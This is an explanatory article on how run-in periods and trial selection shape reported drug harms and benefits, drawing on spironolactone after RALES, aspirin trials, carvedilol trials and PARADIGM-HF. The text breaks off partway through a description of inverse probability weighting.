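*Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (Juurlink, Mamdani, Lee and colleagues, 2004) linked prescription claims to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 and over in Ontario. It used a time-series analysis, which tracks a rate over time and compares the rate after an event with the rate the earlier trend would predict. The main results concern people on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure.

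| Rate per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

All three rates were stable until 1999 and rose significantly from the last quarter of that year, just after RALES was published, according to a French teaching commentary, CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*. For 2001, Juurlink and colleagues estimated 560 more admissions than expected (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more hospital deaths (27 to 120).

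The rise in admissions was large for the number of new users. Per 1,000 patients, there were 115 more prescriptions and 8.6 more admissions, or roughly one extra admission for every 13 extra prescriptions. In RALES, the drug group had about one extra case of serious hyperkalaemia for every 200 people over two years. The comparison is rough because population rates over time can't show whether the people admitted were the new users. The timing makes spironolactone by far the most likely cause, though another change in late 1999 could have contributed.

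Juurlink and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, but this doesn't show that the drug had stopped working. If an additional 12% or so of these patients took it and it lowered their risk of death by 30%, total deaths would fall by only 3% or 4%, which a study like this could easily miss.

### Tayside after the trial

Doctors in Tayside, Scotland, also prescribed much more spironolactone after RALES, but hospital admissions there did not rise as they had in Ontario. Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, linked prescriptions, blood tests and hospital records for a population of about 400,000. Among heart failure patients like those in the Ontario analysis, the rate of use rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001, far higher than in Ontario. Yet the whole region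 had only two admissions for hyperkalaemia in the last quarter of 2001.

Although Tayside is small, chance is unlikely to have hidden an increase on Ontario's scale. If about one in six of Tayside's people were over 65, its older population was about a twentieth the size of Ontario's, and such an increase would have meant nearly 30 extra admissions a year, or about seven a quarter. But hospitals in the two places may have differed in how they recorded hyperkalaemia as a reason for admission.

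Wei and colleagues credit careful monitoring. Between early 1999 and late 2001, the number of spironolactone users doubled, from 1,018 to 2,067, and so did their potassium tests, from 5,246 to 10,534 per half-year. The average therefore stayed at about five tests per patient per half-year. RALES participants had about four tests in their first six months and fewer after that. Some of the Tayside tests came from hospitals, where a few very ill patients may have had many, so the typical patient probably had fewer than five. Even so, Tayside doctors seem to have been testing often before RALES and to have continued as they treated more people.

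In late 2001, 6.9 per 100 of the heart failure patients had an outpatient potassium result above 6 mmol per litre, several times the 2% of the RALES drug group who had serious hyperkalaemia during the whole trial. The outpatient rate had fallen from 9.9 per 100 in early 1999, while milder rises in potassium became more common across the region, as one would expect if doctors were catching the problem early. Of the 578 spironolactone users whose potassium went above 6 between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped the drug and another 6% took a lower dose.

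This explanation warrants caution. Wei and colleagues expected from the start that their region would manage the risk better than Canada. They had no matching count of blood tests in Ontario and did not adjust for other differences between patients. Tayside may also have been unusual within the UK. The MHRA received more reports of high potassium in people taking spironolactone with an ACE inhibitor after 1999, with a peak between 2001 and 2005. But doctors report voluntarily, and the number of reports depends on how many people take the drug and how alert doctors are to the problem.

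### Excluded patients, higher doses and fewer tests

There is good evidence that doctors treated people whom RALES would have excluded. In a US study described in *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, prescriptions rose sevenfold after RALES, and 31% of the patients had creatinine or potassium above the trial's limits. The Ontario patients averaged 78 years old, 13 years older than those in RALES, according to CNGE. About 40% had diabetes, compared with 22% in RALES, and 15% were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can also raise potassium.

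But Tayside doctors also treated patients whom RALES would have excluded. Among heart failure patients there whose potassium rose above 6 mmol/L, 76% had previously had a creatinine above 220 micromoles per litre, almost exactly the RALES limit of 2.5 mg/dL. The limit was therefore a sensible one, although treating patients who had exceeded it did not inevitably lead to a surge in hospital admissions.

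The effect of dose is easier to isolate because researchers have assigned it at random. *Recent Advances and Perspectives on the Use of Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists*, a review, describes a 2019 trial in which Charytan and colleagues gave 129 dialysis patients placebo or 12.5, 25 or 50 mg of spironolactone a day. Hyperkalaemia was more common at higher doses, particularly 50 mg. The trial was small, and overall the drug groups did not differ from placebo in how often potassium exceeded 6.5.

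Higher doses probably added to the harm outside RALES, but they cannot explain why patients did worse in Ontario than in Tayside unless Ontario's doses were higher still. About half of Tayside's heart failure patients took more than 25 mg a day, and a quarter took more than 50 mg, the most RALES allowed. CNGE suggests Canadian doctors had only 75 mg tablets. That is doubtful, because Pfizer Canada's *Product Monograph* (2022) lists tablets of 25 mg and 100 mg.

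Monitoring is therefore the most plausible reason for the difference between the two places, though nobody has tested it directly. Lax monitoring did occur elsewhere. HCPLive (2006) described a study in which only two thirds of spironolactone users had their potassium and creatinine tested, and those with higher creatinine at the start were at greater risk of hyperkalaemia.

The evidence fits the view that kidney function and dose largely determine whose potassium rises, while blood testing determines how many of those patients end up in hospital. A clinic treating patients like those in RALES can get a similarly low rate of harm by copying the trial's dose and blood tests. If its patients have much weaker kidneys, it can copy both and still see more hyperkalaemia than occurred in RALES. RALES also provides no evidence that the drug will help those patients live longer.

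The hyperkalaemia rate in RALES was internally valid, but it was a mistake to apply it to other people, or to treat patients without the tests that had helped keep the rate low.

### Trials in dialysis patients

In 2025, two trials reported what spironolactone does in people whose kidneys have failed altogether. Both had an active run-in.

The larger trial was ACHIEVE, which Walsh, Collister and colleagues ran in 12 countries and reported in *Spironolactone versus placebo in patients undergoing maintenance dialysis (ACHIEVE)* (2025). All 3,565 participants first took 25 mg of spironolactone a day for at least seven weeks, and the investigators randomised the 2,538 who tolerated it and took it reliably. Of the others, about 500 were excluded because they had not taken their pills and about 370 because of hyperkalaemia, while 59 died, according to NephJC's *In ESRD is spironolactone an overACHIEVEr?*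 (2025), a commentary by kidney specialists.

The drug did not help. Each year, about 10.5 per 100 people on spironolactone and 11.3 per 100 on placebo died of cardiovascular causes or went into hospital with heart failure. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur over time, was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.09), where 1 means no difference. The investigators stopped the trial early because it had little chance of showing a benefit.

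Severe hyperkalaemia was still more common on the drug, at 4.97 episodes per 100 patient-years compared with 3.23 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.54, 1.07 to 2.22), according to Medicom's *Spironolactone not useful in dialysis with cardiovascular risk* (2025). That is about one extra episode a year for every 57 people treated, among people who had already taken the drug for weeks without trouble. The rate for everyone who started the drug was probably higher, but nobody can say by how much, because the run-in had no placebo group and some of the 370 would have had high potassium without the drug.

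Mathew (2025), in *Spironolactone in end stage renal disease*, criticises the run-in for introducing selection bias. The investigators defend it in their protocol, *The Aldosterone Blockade for Health Improvement Evaluation in End-Stage Renal Disease (ACHIEVE)* (2025), on the grounds that people who cannot take a drug will not benefit from it. This is reasonable for a trial of benefit, and the run-in hardly weakens the main result, since the drug failed even in the people most likely to do well on it. The argument is weaker for the safety figures, because people who cannot tolerate a drug can still be harmed before they stop taking it.

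The smaller trial, ALCHEMIST, used a gentler run-in of 25 mg every other day for four weeks. Rossignol, Zannad and colleagues (2025) randomised 644 of the 794 people who started it. Heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events were equally common in the two groups (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.73 to 1.36). Potassium rose above 6 mmol/L in 42% of people on spironolactone and 41% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.12, 0.88 to 1.43). This result doesn't rule out a modest effect of the drug, which would be hard to see when kidney failure itself causes so much hyperkalaemia.

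Neither trial covers people with weak kidneys who are not on dialysis, the group most similar to the patients RALES excluded. These people do not have dialysis to remove potassium from their blood. In *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization*, a study of people with chronic kidney disease, spironolactone users had 55 admissions for hyperkalaemia per 1,000 person-years, compared with 19 among non-users, and the risk rose with the dose. A more recent study, *Effect of spironolactone on cardiovascular and renal outcomes*, found a smaller increase in severe hyperkalaemia, 44% after adjustment. Neither study assigned the drug at random, so part of the difference may reflect how ill the patients were when their doctors prescribed it.

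## Aspirin trials that screened out people who did not take their pills

In the ACHIEVE trial of spironolactone, more people left during the run-in because they had not taken their pills than because of high potassium. Investigators often use a run-in mainly to find such people, who would lower both the benefit and the rate of side effects recorded in the drug group. Participants must have taken most of the run-in tablets, often at least 80%, to be randomised.

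In the best-known example, trials of aspirin to prevent heart attacks screened out people who did not take their pills reliably, which raised the measured benefit. The effect on measured harm is harder to predict, because people who take their pills are more exposed to side effects but also tend to be healthier.

### Two trials in doctors

The Physicians' Health Study tested whether aspirin prevented heart disease and whether the nutrient beta carotene prevented cancer in male American doctors. According to Pablos-Méndez and colleagues, it was the first large trial to use a run-in to screen for adherence, meaning how faithfully people take their treatment. In pilot studies, about 20% of participants became non-adherent within six months, but only 1% or 2% a year did after that. A run-in covering those early months could therefore exclude most of the non-adherent participants before the trial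 began.

For 18 weeks the doctors took aspirin, knowing what it was, along with a beta carotene placebo. The investigators then dropped a third of them and randomised the other 22,071. Reported adherence over the next five years was 90%. Men assigned to 325 mg of aspirin every other day had 44% fewer heart attacks than men on placebo (relative risk 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.70).

In *Randomised trial of prophylactic daily aspirin in British male doctors*, Peto, Gray and colleagues (1988) tested 500 mg of aspirin a day in 5,139 men over six years. The trial had no run-in period to exclude men who did not take their pills reliably, and adherence was only 70%. The relative risk was 0.97 (0.73 to 1.24), so there was no clear benefit.

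The two trials, whose contrasting results supporters of run-ins often cite, differed in size and dose as well as in the use of a run-in, and the British control group took no placebo. In 2018 Fralick, Avorn and colleagues suggested in *Application and impact of run-in studies* that the two groups of doctors may also have had different baseline risks of a heart attack. That difference would change the relative risk only if aspirin also worked better in one group than in the other.

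### Estimating the result without a run-in

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues worked out what the American trial would have found if the investigators had randomised everyone who entered the run-in. Let *s* be the share of those people who were randomised, *p* the heart attack rate on placebo and *e* the rate on aspirin. Suppose the dropped men would have taken no aspirin in the trial. Those assigned to aspirin would then have had heart attacks at the placebo rate, so the rate for the whole aspirin group would have been a weighted average:

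revised aspirin rate = *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

Dividing both sides by *p* gives the revised relative risk (RR):

revised RR = observed RR × *s* + (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.67, this is 0.56 × 0.67 + 0.33, or 0.71. The reduction in heart attacks shrinks from 44% to 29%.

The number needed to treat (NNT) is how many people must take a drug to prevent one event, here one heart attack in a year. It is 1 divided by the absolute risk difference, *p* − *e*. Subtracting the revised aspirin rate from *p* leaves *s* × (*p* − *e*), so the difference shrinks in proportion to the share randomised and the NNT grows:

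revised NNT = observed NNT ÷ *s*

In the Physicians' Health Study, 541 people had to be treated with aspirin to prevent one heart attack. Dividing that number by 0.67 gives 807, so doctors would have to prescribe aspirin to about 270 more people for each heart attack prevented.

The calculation assumes that everyone who failed the run-in would have taken no aspirin and got no benefit. This assumption is harsh, since many people who miss pills still take some of them. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues estimate that if the excluded men had taken half their aspirin and got half the benefit, the relative risk would have been 0.64 and the NNT 641.

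It also assumes that the dropped men would have had the same heart attack rate on placebo as the others, but they may well have been less healthy. In 2002, Sesso, Gaziano and colleagues reported in *Comparison of baseline characteristics and mortality experience of participants and nonparticipants* that men who completed the run-in and were randomised had nearly half the death rate of those who were not. Adjusting for illnesses and habits such as smoking barely changed the difference.

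If the dropped men's heart attack rate was also double, the revised relative risk would be 0.78 instead of 0.71. The NNT would still be 807, because it depends on the difference between the two groups' heart attack rates, and adding the same amount to both rates changes their ratio but not their difference. The dropped men's heart attack rate was probably less than double, because among the men randomised to placebo, those who took more of their pills were less likely to die but no less likely to have a heart attack.

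On these assumptions, the run-in accounts for a third to a half of the gap between the American result of 0.56 and the British result of 0.97. Chance could explain much of the rest, because the British trial was small.

### ASCEND

ASCEND tested low-dose aspirin and, separately, fish-oil capsules in people with diabetes but no diagnosed cardiovascular disease. The investigators ran the trial almost entirely by post, so they could not judge in person who was likely to keep taking the treatments. They sent a two-month supply of placebo aspirin and placebo fish-oil capsules to everyone who was eligible and agreed to take part.

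According to *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials*, more than 40% of these people were never randomised, mostly because they no longer wanted to take part or did not answer questionnaires. The investigators randomised the remaining 15,480. Even after this selection, participants assigned to aspirin or its placebo took only about 70% of their tablets over an average of 7.4 years, about the same as in the British trial.

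A rough calculation can test the investigators' claim that the trial would have suffered a "catastrophic" loss of statistical power without the run-in. Suppose a trial of 15,480 people like those ASCEND randomised has a 90% chance of detecting a benefit. If 40% of its participants took no treatment, the measured effect would shrink by 40% and the chance of detecting it would fall to about 50%. Randomising all of the roughly 26,000 people who entered the run-in would raise that chance only to about 70%, still below the smaller trial's original 90%, and would cost more.

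The run-in also accounted for a fairly small part of the selection. The investigators wrote to about 400,000 people, of whom 6% entered the run-in and 4% were randomised. Older people and those in deprived areas were less likely to return a form saying they were willing to take part. The investigators accept that such differences change the absolute benefits and harms, but expect the proportional effects to apply widely.

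That is reasonable for the effect of taking aspirin, but the effect of prescribing it also depends on how many patients take it. A patient who is sure she will take her tablets should use the undiluted figure, while a health service deciding whether to offer aspirin to a million people needs the diluted one. A doctor with one patient will find it hard to know which to use, because doctors are poor at predicting who will take their pills, as Pablos-Méndez and colleagues point out. They add that a negative result after a run-in is especially convincing, since the treatment has failed even in people who took it.

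### Bleeding in people who take their pills

The same formula applies to bleeding, which aspirin makes more likely. In the Physicians' Health Study, the relative risk of needing a blood transfusion was 1.71 on aspirin. If the investigators had randomised all the men who entered the run-in, and the third who were excluded had taken no aspirin, the relative risk would have been about 1.48. By this reasoning, a run-in that selects only for adherence makes the drug look both more harmful and more beneficial than it would be among everyone offered it.

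Pablos-Méndez and colleagues write in their summary that run-ins lead trials to underestimate risk. That is true of run-ins that remove people with side effects, but their formula implies that removing people who simply don't take their pills leads trials to overestimate risk.

The effect of screening people out on the observed bleeding rate also depends on their health. Suppose two thirds of people take their pills reliably and, without aspirin, 3 in every 1,000 of them have a serious bleed each year. The other third are in worse health, and without aspirin 6 in every 1,000 of them have one. Suppose also that aspirin raises the risk by 50% in anyone who takes it.

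| Who is compared | Bleeds per 1,000, control group | Bleeds per 1,000, aspirin group | Extra bleeds | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable pill-takers only, after a run-in | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everyone, and the unreliable third take nothing | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Everyone, and all take their aspirin | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |

The trial with a run-in has the lowest bleeding rate on aspirin, but its estimate of the bleeding aspirin causes, 1.5 per 1,000, is higher than the 1 per 1,000 that would occur if doctors prescribed aspirin to everyone and the unreliable third did not take it. The low rate on aspirin therefore does not show that the run-in made the trial underestimate harm. The estimate is too low only if the unreliable third, who are also sicker, start taking their tablets, for example because a carer hands them out.

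The two trials in doctors fit this pattern loosely. *Estimates of Aspirin's Role in Hemorrhagic Stroke and Intracranial Hemorrhage* compares brain bleeds across five aspirin trials. In the control groups, the yearly risk was about 0.2 per 1,000 people in the Physicians' Health Study, the American trial with the run-in, and 0.6 per 1,000 in the British trial. The estimated excess on aspirin was larger in the American trial, at 0.2 per 1,000 people a year compared with 0.05. But neither excess was statistically significant, and with only 35 brain bleeds in one trial and 19 in the other, the difference could easily be chance.

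The American run-in also used real aspirin, whereas ASCEND's used a placebo. Some of the American men may have stopped taking their pills because aspirin upset their stomachs. In the British trial, where the dose was much higher, a fifth of the doctors taking aspirin gave it up because of indigestion or constipation. A run-in on aspirin would remove many such people before randomisation, which would lower the recorded rate of stomach trouble. It would lower the rate of serious bleeding only if the people with indigestion are also the ones who later bleed. ASCEND's run-in could not have removed anyone for reacting badly to aspirin, so its bleeding results were not affected in this way.

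### Who fails a run-in

*Randomized controlled trials* examined who failed the run-in of a US trial of calcium and vitamin D for preventing bowel polyps. Most participants took a placebo for about three months, but women who wanted to be sure of getting calcium took calcium instead. Of 2,573 medically eligible people, 314 (12%) failed the run-in. Two thirds of them had taken fewer than 80% of their tablets, and the rest withdrew or stopped cooperating.

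Men who had not finished high school had nearly three times the odds of failing the run-in, and single men and younger men were also more likely to fail. Poor health mattered more among women. Those who failed had worse physical health scores in the larger group of women and were taking more prescription medicines in the smaller group. These links support the idea that adherence run-ins remove sicker people, though the links were mostly modest and differed between the groups.

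Failure rates varied more by clinic, from 2% of the men at one to 24% at another. Differences between the clinics' patients may explain some of this, but staff probably also differed in how carefully they chose participants and how hard they worked to keep them. If so, some people who fail a run-in at one clinic would have passed it at another.

People who thought the tablets were giving them side effects had 12 to 29 times the odds of failing, even though the tablets contained only placebo or calcium. They would probably have reported symptoms in either arm of a trial, so removing them should lower the number of adverse events in both arms without much effect on the difference between the arms.

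### Missing information about the people dropped

Readers need to know how many people a run-in removed, why, and what they were like to judge how much it changed a trial's results. Laursen, Paludan-Müller and Hróbjartsson (2019), in *Randomized clinical trials with run-in periods*, checked a random sample of 470 trials published in 2014 and found run-ins in 25. The usual estimate that about 5% of trials have a run-in comes from this study. They found run-ins in 11% of trials that companies helped to design and 3% of others. Trials with run-ins were more than twice as large as the rest, so they probably influence prescribing more than the 5% suggests.

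Among the reports that gave the numbers, the median run-in removed 16% of participants. But 48% of the reports did not give the number removed, 72% did not give all the reasons, and 88% did not describe the people who left. Only two of the 25 reports were complete, and in both of those trials the run-in removed nobody.

Laursen and colleagues also warn that a run-in can threaten internal validity by helping participants work out which treatment they are on. After a run-in on the drug or a placebo, about half the participants switch from one to the other at randomisation, and some may notice. A doctor who had taken aspirin for 18 weeks might guess from a change in how his stomach felt that he was now on placebo. Knowing their treatment can influence what participants report, including side effects.

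*Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials* (Davies, Vrijens and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 run-ins that investigators used specifically to test adherence, nearly all in company-sponsored trials. In the 15 with figures on exclusions, 29% of the people who entered the run-in did not qualify for the main trial. None of the 34 had published any adherence data, so nobody outside the trials can tell how many of the exclusions were for poor adherence. Davies and colleagues judged all 34 to be at critical risk of bias, the worst rating on their scale.

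Most of the investigators measured adherence by counting leftover pills, but participants can hide missed doses by throwing pills away before a visit. A participant who does this passes the run-in and goes on missing pills in the trial, while one who misses the same number but honestly returns the leftovers is dropped.

The same group's 2026 guideline is meant to fix this. Davies and colleagues developed its 20 items, nine on methods and 11 on reporting, through two rounds of expert surveys. Under the guideline, investigators should set the pass mark in advance, support it with evidence that it predicts later adherence, and not rely on their own discretion to decide who continues. The main US, European and UK regulators have published no guidance on how to measure adherence in a run-in, so the guideline fills a gap. But only two of the 49 people in the first survey worked for drug or biotech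 companies, whose trials use run-ins most, and it is too early to know whether those companies will follow it.

### Run-ins in trials of diabetes drugs

Fralick and colleagues tested whether run-in periods make a difference in practice by comparing trials of the same drugs with and without run-ins. They chose four DPP-4 inhibitors, pills that lower blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, because few other new drugs had enough trials of both kinds. Of the 106 trials they found, 88 had a run-in, which lasted four weeks on average.

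Serious adverse events occurred in 4% of patients in the trials with run-ins (95% confidence interval 3% to 5%) and 3% in those without (1% to 4%). The drugs lowered blood sugar by similar amounts in both sets of trials. Similar shares of patients completed the trials, 86% with a run-in and 89% without, so there was no sign that run-ins reduced dropout. Fralick and colleagues conclude that run-ins may be a waste of money in short trials.

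This is good evidence that a typical run-in has little effect on the results of a diabetes trial, but it is a weak test of whether run-ins hide intolerance. In 73% of the run-ins, patients took a placebo, and four weeks on a placebo cannot show who will react badly to a drug. Some of the others involved only diet or exercise. When patients took an active drug, it was most often metformin, an older diabetes medicine, rather than the DPP-4 inhibitor in the trial. So very few of the run-ins could have removed people who could not tolerate the study drug. It is also unclear how many people left because of side effects, since 84% of the trials did not report why patients were excluded.

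The two sets of trials differed in other ways too. Those without run-ins were shorter, at 20 weeks compared with 27, which left less time for harms to appear. Only a third were double-blind, compared with nearly all of those with run-ins, and fewer reported data on serious adverse events. When Fralick and colleagues adjusted for trial length and patients' characteristics, the estimated effect of a run-in on serious events was too imprecise to be useful. They also compared the share of patients who had any serious event, which includes many events the drugs did not cause.

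The larger comparison of cardiovascular trials also found no average difference, and it included trials with run-ins on the study drug. But a trial tests the worry about intolerance better if its investigators counted the people harmed during such a run-in, as they did with the heart failure drug carvedilol.

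## Heart failure trials that tested tolerance before randomisation

Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, a drug that dampens the effect of adrenaline on the heart. It helps a failing heart recover over months, but it can make the illness worse in the first few weeks. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues cite a report that heart failure worsened in up to 44% of patients starting the drug. An active run-in covers those weeks, so it keeps the early harm out of the comparison.

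The investigators in two carvedilol trials of the 1990s, and those who later tested a newer heart failure drug, sacubitril–valsartan, counted the people who left during the run-in. We can use their counts to roughly estimate how much each run-in lowered the recorded harm.

### The US carvedilol trial

In the US trial, 1,197 people took carvedilol during the run-in, and 103 of them (8.6%) were not randomised. The investigators dropped 36 for protocol violations and other administrative reasons. The remaining 67 had adverse events, including 17 whose heart failure worsened and 7 who died.

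*The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality* (1996) reports outcomes for the 1,094 people who were left. After randomisation, 3.2% of those on carvedilol died, compared with 7.8% on placebo. The drug also looked easy to tolerate. Adverse reactions led 5.7% of people to stop taking it, compared with 7.8% on placebo. Chance could explain that difference, but a reader couldn't tell from these figures that carvedilol is hard to start.

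Pablos-Méndez and colleagues then added the run-in events, attributing all 60 non-fatal adverse events to carvedilol in what they call the scenario least favourable to the drug. This raised carvedilol's rate to 5.1 events per 1,000 patient-weeks (one patient-week is one person followed for one week), compared with 2.8 on placebo, for a relative risk of 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.73). Without the run-in events, carvedilol had appeared better tolerated than placebo.

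That figure is an upper bound. Nobody took a placebo during the run-in, so nobody knows how many of the 60 people would have become ill without carvedilol. The calculation also uses too small a denominator. The published rates imply that Pablos-Méndez and colleagues divided the 60 events by about 700 people, roughly the number later assigned to carvedilol. They should have divided by all 1,197 people who took it in the run-in, including those later assigned to placebo.

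Of the 1,197 people who started carvedilol, 60 (5.0%) left the run-in with a non-fatal adverse event. About 91% reached randomisation, and 5.7% of those who continued on the drug stopped later, which adds 5.2 percentage points. So about 10% of people who started carvedilol would have stopped because of an adverse event, rather than the roughly 14% implied by the least favourable scenario.

The run-in had no control group, but the placebo group's later rates allow a rough comparison. If the run-in lasted two or three weeks, as it did in the Australia–New Zealand trial described below, we would expect 7 to 10 deaths and 7 to 10 withdrawals for adverse reactions among 1,197 people at those rates. The seven deaths in the run-in are therefore no evidence that carvedilol killed anyone, but the 60 non-fatal events are far more than we would expect without the drug.

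This estimate probably makes the drug look somewhat worse than it was. The placebo group had already passed the run-in, so its members were probably less prone to problems than the full group that entered it. Investigators may also be quicker to drop someone during a run-in, which is meant to screen people out, than to stop treatment later.

Adding all seven run-in deaths to the carvedilol group would not remove the survival benefit. The group's death rate would rise from 3.2% to about 4%, still about half the rate on placebo.

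### The Australia–New Zealand trial

In the Australia–New Zealand trial, 442 people took carvedilol for two to three weeks before randomisation, and 27 (6%) could not tolerate it. After randomisation, 30 of the 207 people on carvedilol (14.5%) stopped because of adverse effects, compared with 6.3% on placebo. Here the drug looked harder to tolerate than placebo even without counting the run-in events.

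Pablos-Méndez and colleagues added the 27 people who withdrew during the run-in to both the numerator and the denominator for the carvedilol group, which gave 57 out of 234 (24.4%) and a relative risk of 3.9 (2.2 to 6.9). But those 27 came from all 442 people who took the drug, so the denominator should have been 442. On that basis, 6.1% stopped during the run-in and another 13.6% would have stopped later, for a total of 19.7%.

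| People who stopped because of adverse events | US trial | Australia–New Zealand trial |
|---|---|---|
| Carvedilol, after randomisation only | 5.7% | 14.5% |
| Carvedilol, all run-in events charged to that group | about 14% | 24.4% |
| Carvedilol, run-in events divided among everyone who took it | about 10% | about 20% |
| Placebo, after randomisation | 7.8% | 6.3% |

On these figures, the run-in lowered the recorded share of people who stopped carvedilol by nearly half in the US trial and by about a quarter in the other. Both estimates include some people who would have become ill even without the drug.

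The Australia–New Zealand investigators also watched their patients for four weeks before giving them carvedilol. Nobody died suddenly in those weeks, but two people did during the run-in that followed. Those four weeks are the nearest thing either trial had to a control period, though two deaths are too few to tell us much.

The run-in may also have affected the placebo groups, because everyone assigned to placebo had just come off carvedilol. If stopping the drug made some of them ill, their illness would make carvedilol look better by comparison. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues cite digoxin, another heart failure drug. In one trial, taking people off digoxin made worsening heart failure nearly six times as likely (relative risk 5.9, 2.1 to 17.2). In another, starting it cut hospital admissions for heart failure by 28%. If stopping digoxin only removed that benefit, we would expect a relative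 risk of about 1.4. The comparison is loose because the two trials measured different outcomes in different patients, but it is a good reason not to assume that stopping a drug simply reverses the effect of starting it.

### Starting carvedilol after randomisation

Measuring early harm properly requires randomising people before starting the drug. The COPERNICUS trial did this, with no run-in on carvedilol, in people much sicker than most heart failure patients. They had symptoms at rest or on slight exertion, and their hearts pumped out less than 25% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. There was reason to expect problems, because seven of the 56 people in an earlier trial in severe heart failure had left during a three-week run-in on the drug.

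*Effects of Initiating Carvedilol in Patients with Severe Chronic Heart Failure* (Krum, Roecker and colleagues, 2003) covers the first eight weeks of COPERNICUS. Participants started on 3.125 mg twice a day, and doctors raised the dose in steps. In that time, 19 of the 1,156 people on carvedilol died, compared with 25 of the 1,133 on placebo. With so few deaths, the relative risk could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.35, so the trial does not rule out a modest early increase in deaths.

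Worsening heart failure was the only serious adverse event that affected more than 2% of participants, occurring in 5.1% of those on carvedilol and 6.4% of those on placebo. Krum and colleagues conclude that the balance of benefit and risk in the first weeks is similar to that in long-term treatment, and that doctors should feel reassured about prescribing the drug.

In the US trial, 17 people (1.4%) left the run-in because their heart failure had worsened, but some of them would probably have got worse on placebo too. In COPERNICUS, people on placebo had serious worsening at a rate of about 0.8% a week, although they were sicker than the US participants, so the rates are not directly comparable. Some of the worsening reported in up to 44% of patients would probably also have happened on placebo, and that figure may include milder episodes that would not have counted as serious in COPERNICUS.

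However, COPERNICUS excluded people with severe heart failure who needed intensive care, had marked fluid retention or were receiving certain intravenous heart drugs, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Effect of Carvedilol on Survival in Severe Chronic Heart Failure* (2010). A sudden weakening of the heartbeat would be most likely to harm these people. The reassurance therefore applies to patients without excess fluid who start on a low dose.

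Doctors can apply the exclusions used in COPERNICUS. If a patient's legs are swollen, for example, a doctor can wait until the fluid has gone before starting treatment. COPERNICUS therefore gave doctors a safety result they could use when deciding whether to start treatment, which the earlier trials had not done because doctors cannot tell in advance who would pass a run-in.

### Two run-ins in PARADIGM-HF

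Sacubitril–valsartan combines two drugs. Valsartan blocks angiotensin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels, and sacubitril blocks an enzyme that breaks down hormones that widen them. The combination reduces strain on the heart but also lowers blood pressure, so its most common side effect is hypotension, blood pressure low enough to make people dizzy or faint.

PARADIGM-HF, the main trial of sacubitril/valsartan, compared it with the ACE inhibitor enalapril. Cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions for heart failure were less common on the new drug. Of the people taking it, 21.8% had one or the other, compared with 26.5% on enalapril (hazard ratio 0.80, 0.73 to 0.87), as Bozkurt, Nair and colleagues (2022) report in *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure*.

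*Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization* (Desai, Solomon and colleagues, 2016) reports that every participant had to tolerate both treatments before randomisation. They took 10 mg of enalapril twice a day for two weeks, then 200 mg of sacubitril–valsartan twice a day for four to six weeks. Of the 10,521 people who started, 8,442 reached randomisation. The two run-ins removed the other fifth, about half during each stage.

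Cardiologists at a European congress in 2014 asked how much the run-ins had affected the safety results, according to pharmaphorum's *Doctors urge caution on Novartis' heart failure drug*. The article warned that the trial had probably recorded fewer adverse events than doctors would see in practice.

We can check whether testing tolerance before randomisation lowered the observed rate of hypotension, because *Incidence, Predictors, and Outcomes Associated With Hypotensive Episodes Among Heart Failure Patients* (2018) gives the figures for each stage.

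| Stage | People with hypotension | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Enalapril run-in | 136 of 10,513 (1.3%) | 68% of them could not continue |
| Sacubitril–valsartan run-in | 228 of 9,419 (2.4%) | 51% of them could not complete it |
| After randomisation, enalapril | 388 (9.2%) | No difference between the drugs in stopping for hypotension |
| After randomisation, sacubitril–valsartan | 588 (14.0%) | No difference between the drugs in stopping for hypotension |

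Only about 210 of the people who left during the run-ins, or a tenth, had hypotension. About 1.2% of the people who started sacubitril–valsartan had hypotension and dropped out before randomisation. Adding them to the 14.0% who had it after randomisation raises the rate to about 15%. The run-ins therefore lowered the observed rate of hypotension only slightly, and the trial clearly showed that sacubitril–valsartan causes it more often than enalapril.

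The result for people who stopped treatment is less reliable. Participants had already tolerated both drugs for weeks, so they were unlikely to stop either because of low blood pressure. We would therefore expect the trial to find no difference between the drugs whether or not they differ in new patients. The difference during the run-in was not large: about 0.9% of people failed to continue after hypotension on enalapril and 1.2% on sacubitril–valsartan. But people took sacubitril–valsartan for at least twice as long, and only after some of those prone to hypotension had dropped out while taking enalapril.

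The dose of the comparator also matters. The physician Vinay Prasad objected in NEJM's online debate *Perspectives on PARADIGM-HF* (2014) that the trial used a high dose of valsartan but only 20 mg of enalapril a day, whereas an earlier trial, CONSENSUS, had aimed for 40 mg. More enalapril would probably have caused more hypotension and narrowed the difference between the groups. Milton Packer, one of the trial's leaders, replied that CONSENSUS patients could not tolerate the higher dose and averaged 18.4 mg, compared with 18.9 mg in PARADIGM-HF. Prasad pointed out that all CONSENSUS patients were in the most severe class of heart failure, compared with under 1% of those in PARADIGM-HF, so the newer trial's patients might have tolerated a higher dose.

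### Reweighting the people who completed a run-in

Once a trial is over, nobody can go back and randomise the people who left. Researchers can, however, give more weight to the participants who most resemble them. The method, inverse probability weighting, has four steps:

1. Record everyone's characteristics at the start of the run-in, such as blood pressure, kidney function and severity of illness.
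2. Use these to estimate each person's probability of completing the run-in.
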